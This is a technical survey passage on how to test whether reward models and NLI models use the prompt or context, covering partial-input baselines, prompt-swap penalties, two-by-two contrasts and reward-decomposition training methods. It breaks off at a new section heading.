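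A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested on only part of each input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can contain shortcuts even when such a baseline scores poorly. They built a version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the two words together revealed the label. A baseline given one sentence could not use this code, but a model given both could get every label right without understanding either sentence.

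They found a milder case in the real data. A BERT model trained on hypotheses alone reached 70.1 percent accuracy, against 88.3 percent with both sentences. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy from 70.1 to 74.6 percent, which solved 15 percent of the examples that had looked too hard for shortcuts. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". Children who face a camera in photographs are usually smiling, so the model correctly chose contradiction.

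Preference data could contain shortcuts of this kind. Suppose raters prefer responses with short lines whenever the prompt contains the word "poem". A reward model that learned this rule would do worse without the prompt, so a tester might conclude that it uses the whole request when it uses only that one word.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, asked whether models given both sentences use the shortcut. They trained one RoBERTa model on complete SNLI examples, which reached 91 percent accuracy, and another on hypotheses alone, which reached 70 percent. They then chose examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, and that a shortcut could therefore solve. They rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is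 riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl in the premise from a lush green field to the Sahara.

A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and get nearly all of these wrong. On 300 edited SNLI examples, the model trained on both sentences was right 73 percent of the time on average, while the word-counting model, which also had both sentences, was right only 16 percent of the time. But when the edit changed the label from "neither" to "implies", the better model was right only 42 percent of the time, so it did sometimes give its default answer. Another 300 examples from a related task gave accuracies of 75 and 76 percent.

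Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if the teacher hides the context, but may still learn the task properly if the context is available.

Their title is too strong as a general rule. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, tested more models on ten datasets by replacing one part of the input with the same part of another, randomly chosen example. They measured how often the prediction changed when it should have. On MNLI, another NLI dataset, models changed their predictions only 47 to 82 percent of the time. On three reading comprehension datasets, the figure was above 95 percent.

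Models trained on complete inputs were more attentive on the reading comprehension datasets than on MNLI, even though partial-input models had a larger advantage there over always guessing the most common label. That advantage was 26 points for the best hypothesis-only model on MNLI and 32 to 71 points for partial-input models on the reading comprehension datasets.

Accuracy was no better a guide. Giving GPT-3 more worked examples in its prompt improved its accuracy, but on MNLI the share of predictions that changed fell from 93 percent with no examples to 62 percent with three sets of examples. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to T5-large's training data, that share rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, while accuracy stayed at 89.3 percent.

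### Being able to ignore the context and ignoring it

Success without the context shows that the data permit a model to ignore it, not that the model does. Xu and colleagues' test is slightly different from a partial-input baseline, because they trained nothing new. They gave incomplete inputs to models that had learned from complete ones. The difference affects what a good result means:

| Test | What a good result without the context shows |
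|---|---|
| Train a new model without the context | The data contain enough clues to do without it |
| Delete the context from an existing model's input | This model can do without it on these examples |

Neither result shows what the model does when the context is present. To test that, the tester has to edit the context so that the right answer changes, as Srikanth and Rudinger did.

Elazar and colleagues also considered the deletion test but rejected it as naive. Unchanged predictions may mean that the model relies only on the remaining text, or they may result from how it happens to handle incomplete input. This criticism applies to Xu and colleagues' deletion results, but much less to their results from changing the numbers in a question, since the altered question is still an ordinary one.

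*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same lesson to language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It treats whether a cue predicts the label and whether the judge follows that cue as separate questions. To test the judge, the researchers edit a record of the agent's actions, moving the cue but leaving the error in place. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must be responsible.

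### Response-only accuracy on preference benchmarks

For preference data, the equivalent of a hypothesis-only model is a response-only model, which a developer trains and tests on responses without their prompts.

There appears to be no published response-only accuracy for RewardBench 2. The baseline Malik and colleagues report is random guessing, and beating it is weak evidence that a model uses the prompt. The way they built the benchmark suggests that response-only accuracy would differ a lot between domains.

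Their Safety domain looks the easiest to do well on without the prompt. Each item has four responses, only one of which is correct, and one response does not comply with the request while the other three do. A model that always favoured refusals could therefore do very well without reading any request. Response-only success would be less worrying in the Factuality domain. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false under any prompt, so a reward model can reasonably mark it down without one.

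Precise instructions should be the hardest to judge from the responses alone. If the prompt says to answer without the letter "u", little in the response shows that the letter matters, though avoiding it might make the wording noticeably odd. The top model scored 96.7 percent on Safety and 66.3 percent on precise instructions. A model that made little use of the prompt would show a gap like this, but so would one that used every prompt and had difficulty with exact constraints.

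*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) applies the partial-input idea to the response. It trained reward models on preference pairs after cutting both responses to their first 50, 40, 33 or 25 percent. The models trained on 50 or 40 percent did about as well on RewardBench as models trained on complete responses, and those trained on 33 or 25 percent did slightly worse. Much of the information about which response raters preferred is therefore available early in the text. This doesn't show that a reward model trained on complete responses ignores the second half, just as hypothesis-only accuracy doesn't show that NLI models ignore the premise.

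### Newer reward models and judges

No study appears to have repeated all three of Xu and colleagues' measures on reward models from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who replaced the prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." or removed it. They studied comparisons between prompts, so their results concern the general level of scores for each prompt, not how the responses to that prompt are ranked.

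Scores still clustered by original prompt after every prompt was replaced with the same instruction. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges, the share of score variation between prompts changed by less than 0.06. Since the judges saw the same instruction every time, this clustering can only have come from the responses, because four answers about tax law, for example, will resemble one another whatever precedes them.

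Replacing the prompt had a larger effect when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the average score for each prompt with the average human rating of its responses. On HelpSteer, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The scores still differed from one prompt to another, but the differences no longer had much to do with quality. They warn that some of the drop could come from the fixed instruction making the input unusual.

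Removing the question can also improve a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studied language models that look for unsupported claims in answers, including "blind" judges, which don't see the source document. Removing the question raised a blind judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790, although the researchers had predicted a drop of at least 0.10. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on good and bad answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

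The question probably influenced the judge and made it worse, since the judge improved so much when the question was removed. The change in format could also explain the improvement. The source document, by contrast, helped three judges, raising their F1 scores from around 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48. F1 combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

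## Swapping in a different prompt

A tester who deletes the prompt has to wonder how much of the result comes from the strange input. A prompt swap avoids the empty space by keeping the response, putting a different prompt before it, and scoring it again. If x is the response's own prompt and x′ is the replacement, the fall in score is the wrong-prompt penalty:

penalty = r(x, y) − r(x′, y)

A reward model should score "Boil the egg for six minutes, then cool it in cold water" high after a question about soft-boiled eggs and low after a request to explain mortgages. If the two scores are about equal, the model is probably scoring the sentence by itself, without using the prompt.

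A swapped input is still somewhat unusual. The prompt and response are both real text and the chat template is intact, but reward model training data rarely pairs a question about mortgages with a recipe.

### What each replacement tests

The choice of replacement determines what a penalty can show.

| Replacement | What it has in common with the original prompt | What the swap tests |
|---|---|---|
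| Random prompt from the same dataset | Little | Whether the score depends on any match between prompt and response |
| Most similar prompt in the dataset | Some words or part of the topic | Whether the penalty survives when the two prompts look alike |
| Random prompt of equal length | Length | Whether prompt length explains the penalty |
| Related task | Topic | Whether the score depends on what the user asks for |
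| Fixed generic instruction | Nothing, and it is the same for every response | How much scores vary because of the responses alone |
| Paraphrase | Meaning | Whether the score depends on wording that should not matter |

For the egg question, a related task might be "How do I poach an egg?", and a paraphrase might be "I like boiled eggs runny. How many minutes do they need?" Swapping in the related task should lower the score. The paraphrase should not change it, so it gives a baseline for the penalty, as it does for counting reversals.

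Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used all six kinds of replacement prompt. They paired each response with four random prompts, four similar ones, and four whose word count was within 10 percent of the original prompt's. They measured similarity in two ways, by shared words and by sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote three related tasks and three paraphrases for each prompt. A larger model later judged that 90 percent of the paraphrases preserved the task.

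### Why a fall in score is ambiguous

Pairwise training doesn't constrain the prompt offset, which is the amount c(x) that a model adds to the score of every response under prompt x. Swapping x for x′ changes this offset along with everything else that depends on the prompt, so the penalty includes an extra c(x) − c(x′) that doesn't depend on the response.

A prompt-blind model can therefore have a large penalty. If it gives every answer 1 point more after the egg question and 2 points less after the mortgage question, the egg answer loses 3 points in the swap, and so does any other answer. A replacement prompt with a high offset can also hide a real mismatch. The ambiguity is smaller for a model trained on ratings, because ratings constrain the offset.

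If the replacements are random prompts from the same dataset, each prompt appears about as often as a replacement as it does as an original, so the offsets mostly cancel in the average penalty. They don't cancel in a single swap, or in a count of how often the original prompt gives the higher score. If a language model wrote the replacements, the offsets may not cancel even on average, because reward models could score all responses higher or lower after machine-written prompts.

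### The two-by-two contrast

A second response removes the ambiguity without any averaging. The tester takes two prompts, x₁ and x₂, with a response written for each, y₁ and y₂, and scores all four combinations. Write each score as an amount for the prompt, an amount for the response, and whatever is left over:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + g(x, y)

The two-by-two contrast is the difference between the two margins:

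D = [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₁, y₂)] − [r(x₂, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)]

In the first bracket a(x₁) cancels, and in the second a(x₂) does, so each bracket contains b(y₁) − b(y₂) plus leftovers. Subtracting the second bracket from the first removes the response amounts as well:

D = g(x₁, y₁) − g(x₁, y₂) − g(x₂, y₁) + g(x₂, y₂)

D contains only the interaction between prompt and response. A prompt offset of any size has no effect on it, and neither does a tendency to score one response higher under both prompts. D is also the sum of the two wrong-prompt penalties, one for each response. The difference between the prompt offsets raises one penalty and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels in the sum.

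For an example, take two questions from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*. One asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and the answer is cyan, magenta and yellow. The other asks about additive models, where the answer is red, green and blue. Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores:

| | Cyan, magenta, yellow | Red, green, blue | Margin |
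|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive question | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Additive question | 2.5 | 3.8 | −1.3 |

A tester who tried the prompt swap with only the answer "cyan, magenta and yellow" would see the score rise from 1.5 to 2.5 under the wrong question, and the model would look broken. With only "red, green and blue", the score would fall from 3.8 to 1.8, and the same model would look excellent.

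The contrast is −0.3 − (−1.3) = 1.0. The scores start from a base of 1.0, plus 1.5 for the additive question, 0.8 for "red, green and blue", and a bonus of 0.5 for each correct match. The contrast equals the sum of the two bonuses because the other terms cancel.

This model still ranks "red, green and blue" first under both questions. The prompt changes the margin but not the order, so in practice the model is prompt-blind for this pair. Evaluations should therefore report the contrast alongside the number of cases in which both margins have the right sign.

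A change in the scale of a model's scores can also produce a nonzero contrast, even without matching. Suppose a model gives two responses scores of 2 and 1 under one prompt and doubles both scores under another. The margins are 1 and 2, so the contrast is −1, although only the scale changed. Across many random pairs of prompts, such changes should raise the contrast about as often as they lower it, so a clearly positive average is better evidence of matching than any single value.

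Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B this way in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, where that difference should not affect the answer. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and scored each under both versions, keeping only responses that did not mention the attribute.

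The average response scored 0.243 points higher when the prompt described a white person than when it described a black person. The gap was 0.331 for responses originally written for the white version and 0.153 for those written for the black version. If changing the prompt had only added a constant offset, these two gaps would have been equal. Their difference, 0.178, is the average two-by-two contrast, and half of it, about 0.09, is the average bonus a response got under its own prompt. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. For both attributes, the white or male version also raised scores by a constant of about 0.24, whichever version the response was written for.

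The ideal contrast is large for the colour questions but zero here, because the detail that changed was irrelevant. The model does use its prompt, but in a way it shouldn't. Demir and colleagues point out that the constant preference doesn't affect GRPO training, while the bonus does, because it rewards a language model for tailoring its answers to race or gender.

### Wrong-prompt penalties in current reward models

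Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the largest set of prompt swaps on recent reward models. Their main results cover six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the HelpSteer2 validation set, which has 519 prompts with two responses each. The first three models in the table learned from preference pairs and the last three from ratings. Penalties are in standard deviations of each model's scores under the original prompts. The paraphrase column shows the average absolute change.

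| Reward model | Random prompt | Most similar prompt (embeddings) | Equal length | Related task | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.14 | 2.16 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 3.16 | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.17 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 2.16 | 0.20 |
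| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 2.93 | 3.35 | 1.77 | 0.12 |

Every one of these models gives scores that depend on the prompt. Swapping in a wrong prompt lowers the score at least five times as much as rewording the original, and prompt length explains almost none of the drop. The most similar prompt lowers the score nearly as much as a random one, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because, in a set of about 500 prompts, the closest match to a question about eggs may be a question about bread.

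Match accuracy is the share of responses that score higher under their own prompt than under every replacement. It was between 88 and 99 percent with four random prompts (chance is 20 percent) and between 94 and 97 percent with three related tasks (chance is 25 percent). Thirteen scorers, including larger reward models and three language models used as judges, had accuracies between 86 and 99 percent on the original HelpSteer dataset.

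Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also checked for offsets by replacing every response with "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." This reply fits no prompt in particular, so if the original prompt still tends to give the higher score, the cause is probably the prompt alone. Against random prompts, match accuracy fell to between 19 and 21 percent. That is reassuring but nearly inevitable, because once its response is replaced, the original prompt is just another random prompt.

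The related tasks are the more useful check. With the fixed reply, five of the seven models were at chance, but DPA-Mistral-7B reached 43 percent and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B reached 47 percent. Both tend to score even a polite reply with no content higher after the original prompts than after the machine-written ones, so part of their penalty on related tasks comes from the prompts themselves rather than from how well the reply fits them.

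A single swap gives a noisy result because the score depends on which wrong prompt is used. When the researchers split the scores into separate effects, the match between a response and its own prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response itself. The choice of wrong prompt affected the score about as much as the choice of response.

The penalty for Tulu-3-8B-RM is low partly because of how it is scaled. The penalty is divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores, which is inflated because about 64 percent of their variance lies between prompts. Dividing instead by the spread among responses to the same prompt raises Tulu's penalty from 1.1 to roughly 1.8. The same correction puts the other five models between 4.0 and 5.2, so Tulu still has the smallest penalty for a wrong prompt.

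The same complication affects a comparison of training methods. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same HelpSteer2 data, some on ratings and some with the Bradley-Terry loss. The two kinds of model ranked held-out pairs about equally well, at 74 and 75 percent, but the average penalty was 2.75 for models trained on ratings and 2.00 for the others. Correcting for units changes these to roughly 3.4 and 2.9. Training on ratings may well make a model more sensitive to mismatched prompts, though by less than the original figures suggest.

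Formatting matters more than either of these. Removing the marker at the end of the response cut the penalty of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from 3.16 to 0.51 and that of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B from 3.25 to 0.28. This is probably because the scalar head was trained on the vector at that marker and must use another token's vector when the marker is missing. A tester whose code drops the marker could wrongly conclude from the malformed input that a model hardly uses its prompt.

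### Why scores still cluster under a generic instruction

Scores for responses to the same prompt tend to be closer to each other than scores for responses to different prompts. This clustering does not necessarily show that the model uses the prompt, even though the clustered responses share one.

On HelpSteer, 45 to 65 percent of the variance in each of the six models' scores was between prompts. When a generic instruction such as "Please respond." replaced every prompt, 47 to 79 percent of the variance was still between responses grouped by their original prompts, and the share rose for four of the six models. The models could no longer see those prompts, so the clustering had to come from the responses, as with the Claude judges.

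Clustering can also come from offsets alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that adding an offset to the scores for each prompt can move the between-prompt share to any value from 0 up to but not including 1, without changing any ranking. So a model with a high share may not use its prompt to judge responses, and a model whose share stays the same after a swap may still use it.

Scores still clustered by prompt under the generic instruction, and the share of variance stayed high, but most models gave high average scores to a quite different set of prompts than they had with the real text. For each HelpSteer prompt, the researchers compared the average score of its responses with and without the real prompt. The correlation between the two was 0.54 for Tulu-3-8B-RM but 0.20 or less for the other five models, including 0.01 for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B.

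Human ratings help show which version was more sensible. Under the generic instruction, the models' average scores for each prompt mostly stopped tracking the average human ratings. Unlike the amount of clustering, this loss of agreement is evidence that the models needed the real prompts to tell which ones had been answered well.

The same data give some evidence about rankings, which matter more for best-of-N selection. Among responses to the same HelpSteer prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in human rating went with an increase of 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations in the six models' scores. Under the generic instruction, the score change fell to between −0.19 and 0.21, and was negative for three models. On HelpSteer2, the range fell from 0.27–0.53 to 0.07–0.23.

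The unusual input may explain some of this drop, but the drop is much larger than the one Xu and colleagues found when they deleted questions from mathematics problems. Answers to everyday requests restate the question less fully than worked solutions do, which could explain the difference.

### What topic matching can achieve

Detecting a random prompt is easy. A program that only counted the words shared by prompt and response would often match an answer about eggs to a question about eggs rather than one about mortgages, without understanding the text. A 600-million-parameter Skywork model had a match accuracy of 99 percent against random prompts, the same as the 8-billion-parameter one.

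The six larger models had match accuracies between 88 and 99 percent, but they scored only 30 to 49 percent on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, such as avoiding a particular letter. A model with high match accuracy can still give scores that depend strongly on whether the response is about the right subject while barely depending on whether it does what the user asked.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested replacements closer to the original prompt, using 170 to 199 HelpSteer2 prompts. When the replacement moved the request to a different domain, the six models' penalties were roughly three quarters or more of those for a random prompt. The penalties were between about a fifth and just over a half of the random-prompt level when the replacement asked only part of the original question, or the original question and something more.

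Topic matching would produce that pattern, but a good reward model would show some of it too. An answer to the whole question usually also answers part of it, so the score shouldn't fall far. This may be why 21 to 31 percent of responses scored no higher under their own prompt than under the partial question. A small drop in score is evidence against the model only if the response is wrong for the new prompt.

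The colour questions meet that condition. They differ in one word and both answers are about primary colours, but each answer is wrong for the other question. Shen and colleagues collected such pairs in a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. They took prompts from datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing, and kept pairs with an embedding similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, a range meant to select prompts that look alike but differ in meaning.

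They measured response consistency, which is how often the right response scores higher than the other one under a fixed prompt, and instruction consistency, which is how often a fixed response scores higher with its own prompt than with the other one. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B and trained separately for each dataset averaged 53.6 percent on the first and 49.4 percent on the second, where guessing yields 50. The researchers themselves, judging 100 examples by majority vote, reached 82.8 and 81.7 percent.

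Those were small models from 2023, and newer ones may do much better. The results also don't prove that the LLaMA models didn't use their prompts. The model in the invented colour example has a positive two-by-two contrast, but it would score 50 percent on both measures if the tester checked both questions and both answers, because its offset decides one comparison and its bias toward "red, green and blue" decides the other. Instruction consistency is especially sensitive to offsets because pairwise training never compares the same response under two prompts.

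Pairs of closely related prompts are harder to build than random swaps. Changing a number in a mathematics problem, as Xu and colleagues did, usually makes the old solution wrong, but no such simple edit exists for a request for a condolence letter. A tester with limited time could start with random prompts as a quick check for gross failures, then spend most of the time on closely related prompts, scoring both responses under both prompts. A model that only matches topics would show large penalties for random swaps but contrasts near zero for closely related prompts.

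## Separating the part of the reward that needs the prompt

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) split each reward model score into a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related reward, which is the remainder. They then use the split to choose which preference pairs to train on, which may help developers whose reward models make little use of the prompt.

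Mao and colleagues first took two datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and recomputed each response pair's margin under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The margins stayed centred on their original values. The researchers conclude that this model's preferences depend mainly on the responses.

This result is compatible with the large wrong-prompt penalties that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured. Two answers about eggs are both irrelevant to a question about mortgages, and if each loses 3 points, the margin between them stays the same. QRM-Llama3-8B had also trained on these pairs, so it may have memorised which response won. Its margins might change more on pairs it had never seen.

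### Defining the two parts

The split has an additive form:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here r₂ is the prompt-free reward and r₁ the prompt-related one. Estimating r₂ by averaging a response's score over many prompts can mislead, as a counterexample from Mao and colleagues shows. Suppose response y₁ scores 1,000,000 and y₂ scores 0 under 0.1 percent of prompts, while y₁ scores 0 and y₂ scores 1 under all the others. The averages are about 1,000 for y₁ and 1 for y₂, so y₁ looks far better, although y₂ scores higher under 99.9 percent of prompts.

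They therefore average preferences instead of scores. Let m(x) be the margin of y₁ over y₂ under prompt x. Mao and colleagues define four random labels, each of which names one response as the winner:

- W follows the full model's preference under prompt x, so it names y₁ with probability σ(m(x)).
- W̃ follows the average of that probability over the prompts that could have led to these two responses.
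- Z follows the prompt-related margin alone.
- Z̃ follows the prompt-free margin alone.

Two conditions limit what each part can contain. They use mutual information (MI), which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

MI(Z, W̃) = 0

MI(Z̃, W̃) = MI(Z̃, W)

Under the first condition, the prompt-related label gives no information about the average preference. Under the second, the prompt-free label gives no more information about the full preference than about the average one, so it contains no information that depends on the prompt.

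A useless split also meets both conditions. If the prompt-related margin is infinitely large and the prompt-free margin infinitely negative for every pair, both labels are constant and carry no information. Mao and colleagues rule this out by also requiring Z to have the highest possible entropy, meaning that it is as uncertain as possible.

They prove that a solution exists in which the prompt-related part favours neither response on average. Writing d for the prompt-free margin, this means:

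average over x of σ(m(x) − d) = 1/2

The prompt-related margin under prompt x is then m(x) − d. The average falls as d rises, so a binary search can find the d that makes the average 1/2, without a second model. In the counterexample, d is about −1, which correctly favours y₂.

In the invented colour scores from the previous section, the margin of "cyan, magenta, yellow" over "red, green, blue" was −0.3 under the subtractive question and −1.3 under the additive one. If both questions count equally, d is −0.8, which equals the built-in preference for "red, green, blue". The prompt-related margins are then 0.5 and −0.5, so this part of the reward favours the right answer to both questions, while the full model favours the wrong answer to the subtractive one.

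### How much each prompt counts

In principle, each prompt's weight should be proportional to how likely it was to produce both responses. A developer with access to the language model that generated the responses can calculate this from its token probabilities. For datasets where that model is unavailable, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among the other sampled prompts.

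The choice of p can change the result a lot. Suppose the two colour answers were collected for the subtractive question:

| Weight p on the subtractive question | Prompt-free margin | Prompt-related margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0 |

At p = 1, the whole margin counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate because, with only one prompt, the data contain no evidence that a different prompt would change the preference. The prompt-related share therefore depends on the tester's choices as well as the model, so a comparison of two models must use the same weights and sample of prompts.

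Mao and colleagues split the reward into two parts only to guide training. They don't use the prompt-related part as a score on its own, because a real model's reward may not be the sum of the two parts.

### Choosing which pairs to train on

Bradley-Terry training increases the total margin (chosen reward minus rejected reward) without controlling which part of it grows. Mao and colleagues want the prompt-related margin to grow while the prompt-free margin stays close to zero, so they update the model on pairs whose prompt-free margin is small or negative.

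If the prompt-free margin is negative, the model's general preference favours the rejected response, and training on the pair can correct it. If the margin is large and positive, training on the pair helps little. The gradient is already close to zero if the prompt-related margin is also large, and if it is small, an update could strengthen a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt.

During training, a clustering algorithm splits each batch into pairs with small and large prompt-free margins, and the threshold is a moving average of the boundary between the two groups. Pairs above the threshold return to the pool, up to a limited number of times, because their margins change as the model learns. The method needs no extra model or labels, but estimating d for one pair requires scoring both responses under every sampled prompt.

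Mao and colleagues first tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a deliberately biased dataset, in which the chosen response was longer in 80 percent of pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6 percent with ordinary training and 55.8 percent with their method. The method selected more of the pairs in which the shorter response was preferred.

In another test, they copied pairs, added an instruction to the prompt and reversed the label. If the longer response had originally won, the new prompt ended with "Give a response that is as short as possible." Ordinary training on the mixture of original and altered pairs scored 46.4 percent on RewardBench, compared with 51.6 for their method and 52.0 for training on the original pairs alone. This is weak evidence that the model learned to follow length instructions, because RewardBench wasn't designed to test them and the method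 partly succeeded by favouring the original pairs.

With larger models and 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the gains were bigger:

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66% | 70% | 75% |

These are average RewardBench accuracies over three training runs. RRM, the rival method in the middle column, adds mismatched responses to the training data.

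The gains carried over to language models. Mao and colleagues used their reward models to label data for direct preference optimisation and measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The length-corrected win rate was 30.5 percent with ordinary training, 39.5 percent with RRM and 40.6 percent with their method, though the gap between RRM and their method was within the variation between runs. When the reward model instead picked the best of 32 responses, the win rates were 35.8, 41.1 and 44.7 percent, respectively.

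### Adding responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the training data. Both responses in an ordinary pair address the prompt, so the model never has to reject a response for answering a different question. If the chosen response is longer in 80 percent of pairs, a model can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting tokens.

Their solution combines each pair with two others from the dataset and keeps the first pair's prompt. The six responses can form 15 pairs, including the original. Eight of these match a response written for this prompt with one written for another, and the response to this prompt is labeled the winner, even if human raters had rejected it. In the other six, neither response was written for this prompt, so the label is a tie. This spreads length, bold type and stock phrases more evenly between winners and losers.

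Most of the new pairs may be too easy to teach the model anything, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million new pairs, roughly a third of those checked, to add to the original 700,000. Many of the pairs they kept were probably ties, since an ordinary model that confidently prefers one of two irrelevant responses would be off by at least that much.

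The augmented data raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent on hard chat questions but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent on reasoning questions. The length-corrected win rate of a language model trained with direct preference optimisation rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent.

Some of this gain may not come from better use of the prompt. About 60 percent of the chosen responses in the original data were longer than the rejected ones, and the augmentation largely removed that imbalance. When the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of its picks fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. The ties made little difference. Without them, the win rate was 51.7 percent instead of 52.5, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, was slightly higher.

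Training on the remaining new pairs mostly rewards matching the topic, which even a small reward model can do well. It doesn't teach a model to tell "six minutes" from "ten minutes" when both answers are about eggs. Mao and colleagues object that training on artificial mismatches can interfere with learning the preferences people actually expressed.

### Predicting the prompt from the response

If a response does what its prompt asks, you should be able to work out roughly what the prompt was. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses this idea as a training signal. They train a decoder, a small model that predicts the prompt's embedding from a representation of the response. The prediction error is the Semantic Alignment Score, and a lower score means a closer match.

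The decoder learned from 20,000 prompts with four responses each, most of them written by different language models. Responses to the same prompt should share its intent but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. It gave the chosen response a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy at telling chosen responses from rejected ones was 48.7 percent, about chance, so the score alone can't identify the better response. Lu and colleagues see this result as a sign that the score adds information that human labels don't contain.

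They add the difference between the two errors to the margin during training:

loss = −log σ(m + k(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the decoder's errors for the chosen and rejected responses, and k sets the strength. Suppose the chosen response matches the prompt better, and the added term is −1. A margin of 1.5 then gives a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.20, so training pushes harder to widen the margin. If the rejected response matches better, the push is weaker.

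On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised accuracy across all RewardBench pairs from 83.2 to 86.8 percent. In best-of-8 selection, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 48.3 to 49.9 percent, and the uncorrected rate did not change.

Lu and colleagues also tested more directly whether the models use the prompt. They lengthened chosen responses in two ways, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly away from the question. The ordinary reward model ranked the on-topic version higher 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing, and the new model did so 64.2 percent of the time. This test is better evidence of prompt use than a benchmark average, but the new model still gets more than a third of these cases wrong, which is a serious weakness.

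Refusals are a problem for this method because a good refusal of a dangerous request can look off-topic, while a harmful answer matches the request closely. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen response matches the request much less closely than the rejected one, which affects about 7 percent of pairs. Accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7 to 88.2 percent, and from 83.2 to 79.1 percent in a 2-billion-parameter model.

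### Comparing the methods

The published gains are hard to compare because the researchers used different data and base models. Lu and colleagues re-ran RRM on their own data and got 85.9 percent with the 9-billion-parameter model, just below their method's 86.8 percent. With the smaller model, RRM scored 75.5 percent and their method 74.5 percent. They had to adapt RRM's ties to a Bradley-Terry model, so this was not an exact replication.

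The effect of RRM on particular skills also varied. In the original experiment, safety improved and reasoning got worse. In Lu and colleagues' version, safety fell from 89.7 to 81.0 percent and reasoning rose from 82.9 to 91.4 percent. In Mao and colleagues' version, both improved. Liu and colleagues had suggested that irrelevant features matter less in mathematics and coding, but reasoning improved in both later versions, which makes it doubtful that the original loss had a general cause.

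Other papers address the use of context more directly. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues) reports that reward models often give only a small share of their attention to the context. *DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that pairs whose quality depends only weakly on the context make a model more likely to ignore the context. It adds a training term that increases the mutual information between the context and the reward, given the response.

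A prompt offset can satisfy a term like this without improving any ranking. Applying the term to margins would avoid this problem.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead generates training examples that separate the causes of quality from irrelevant features. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduces the information that scores contain about particular biased attributes, such as length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppressing one attribute can shift optimisation to another that correlates with it. A model that no longer rewards length might reward headings instead, and use the prompt no more than before.

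### When prompt-free reward is legitimate

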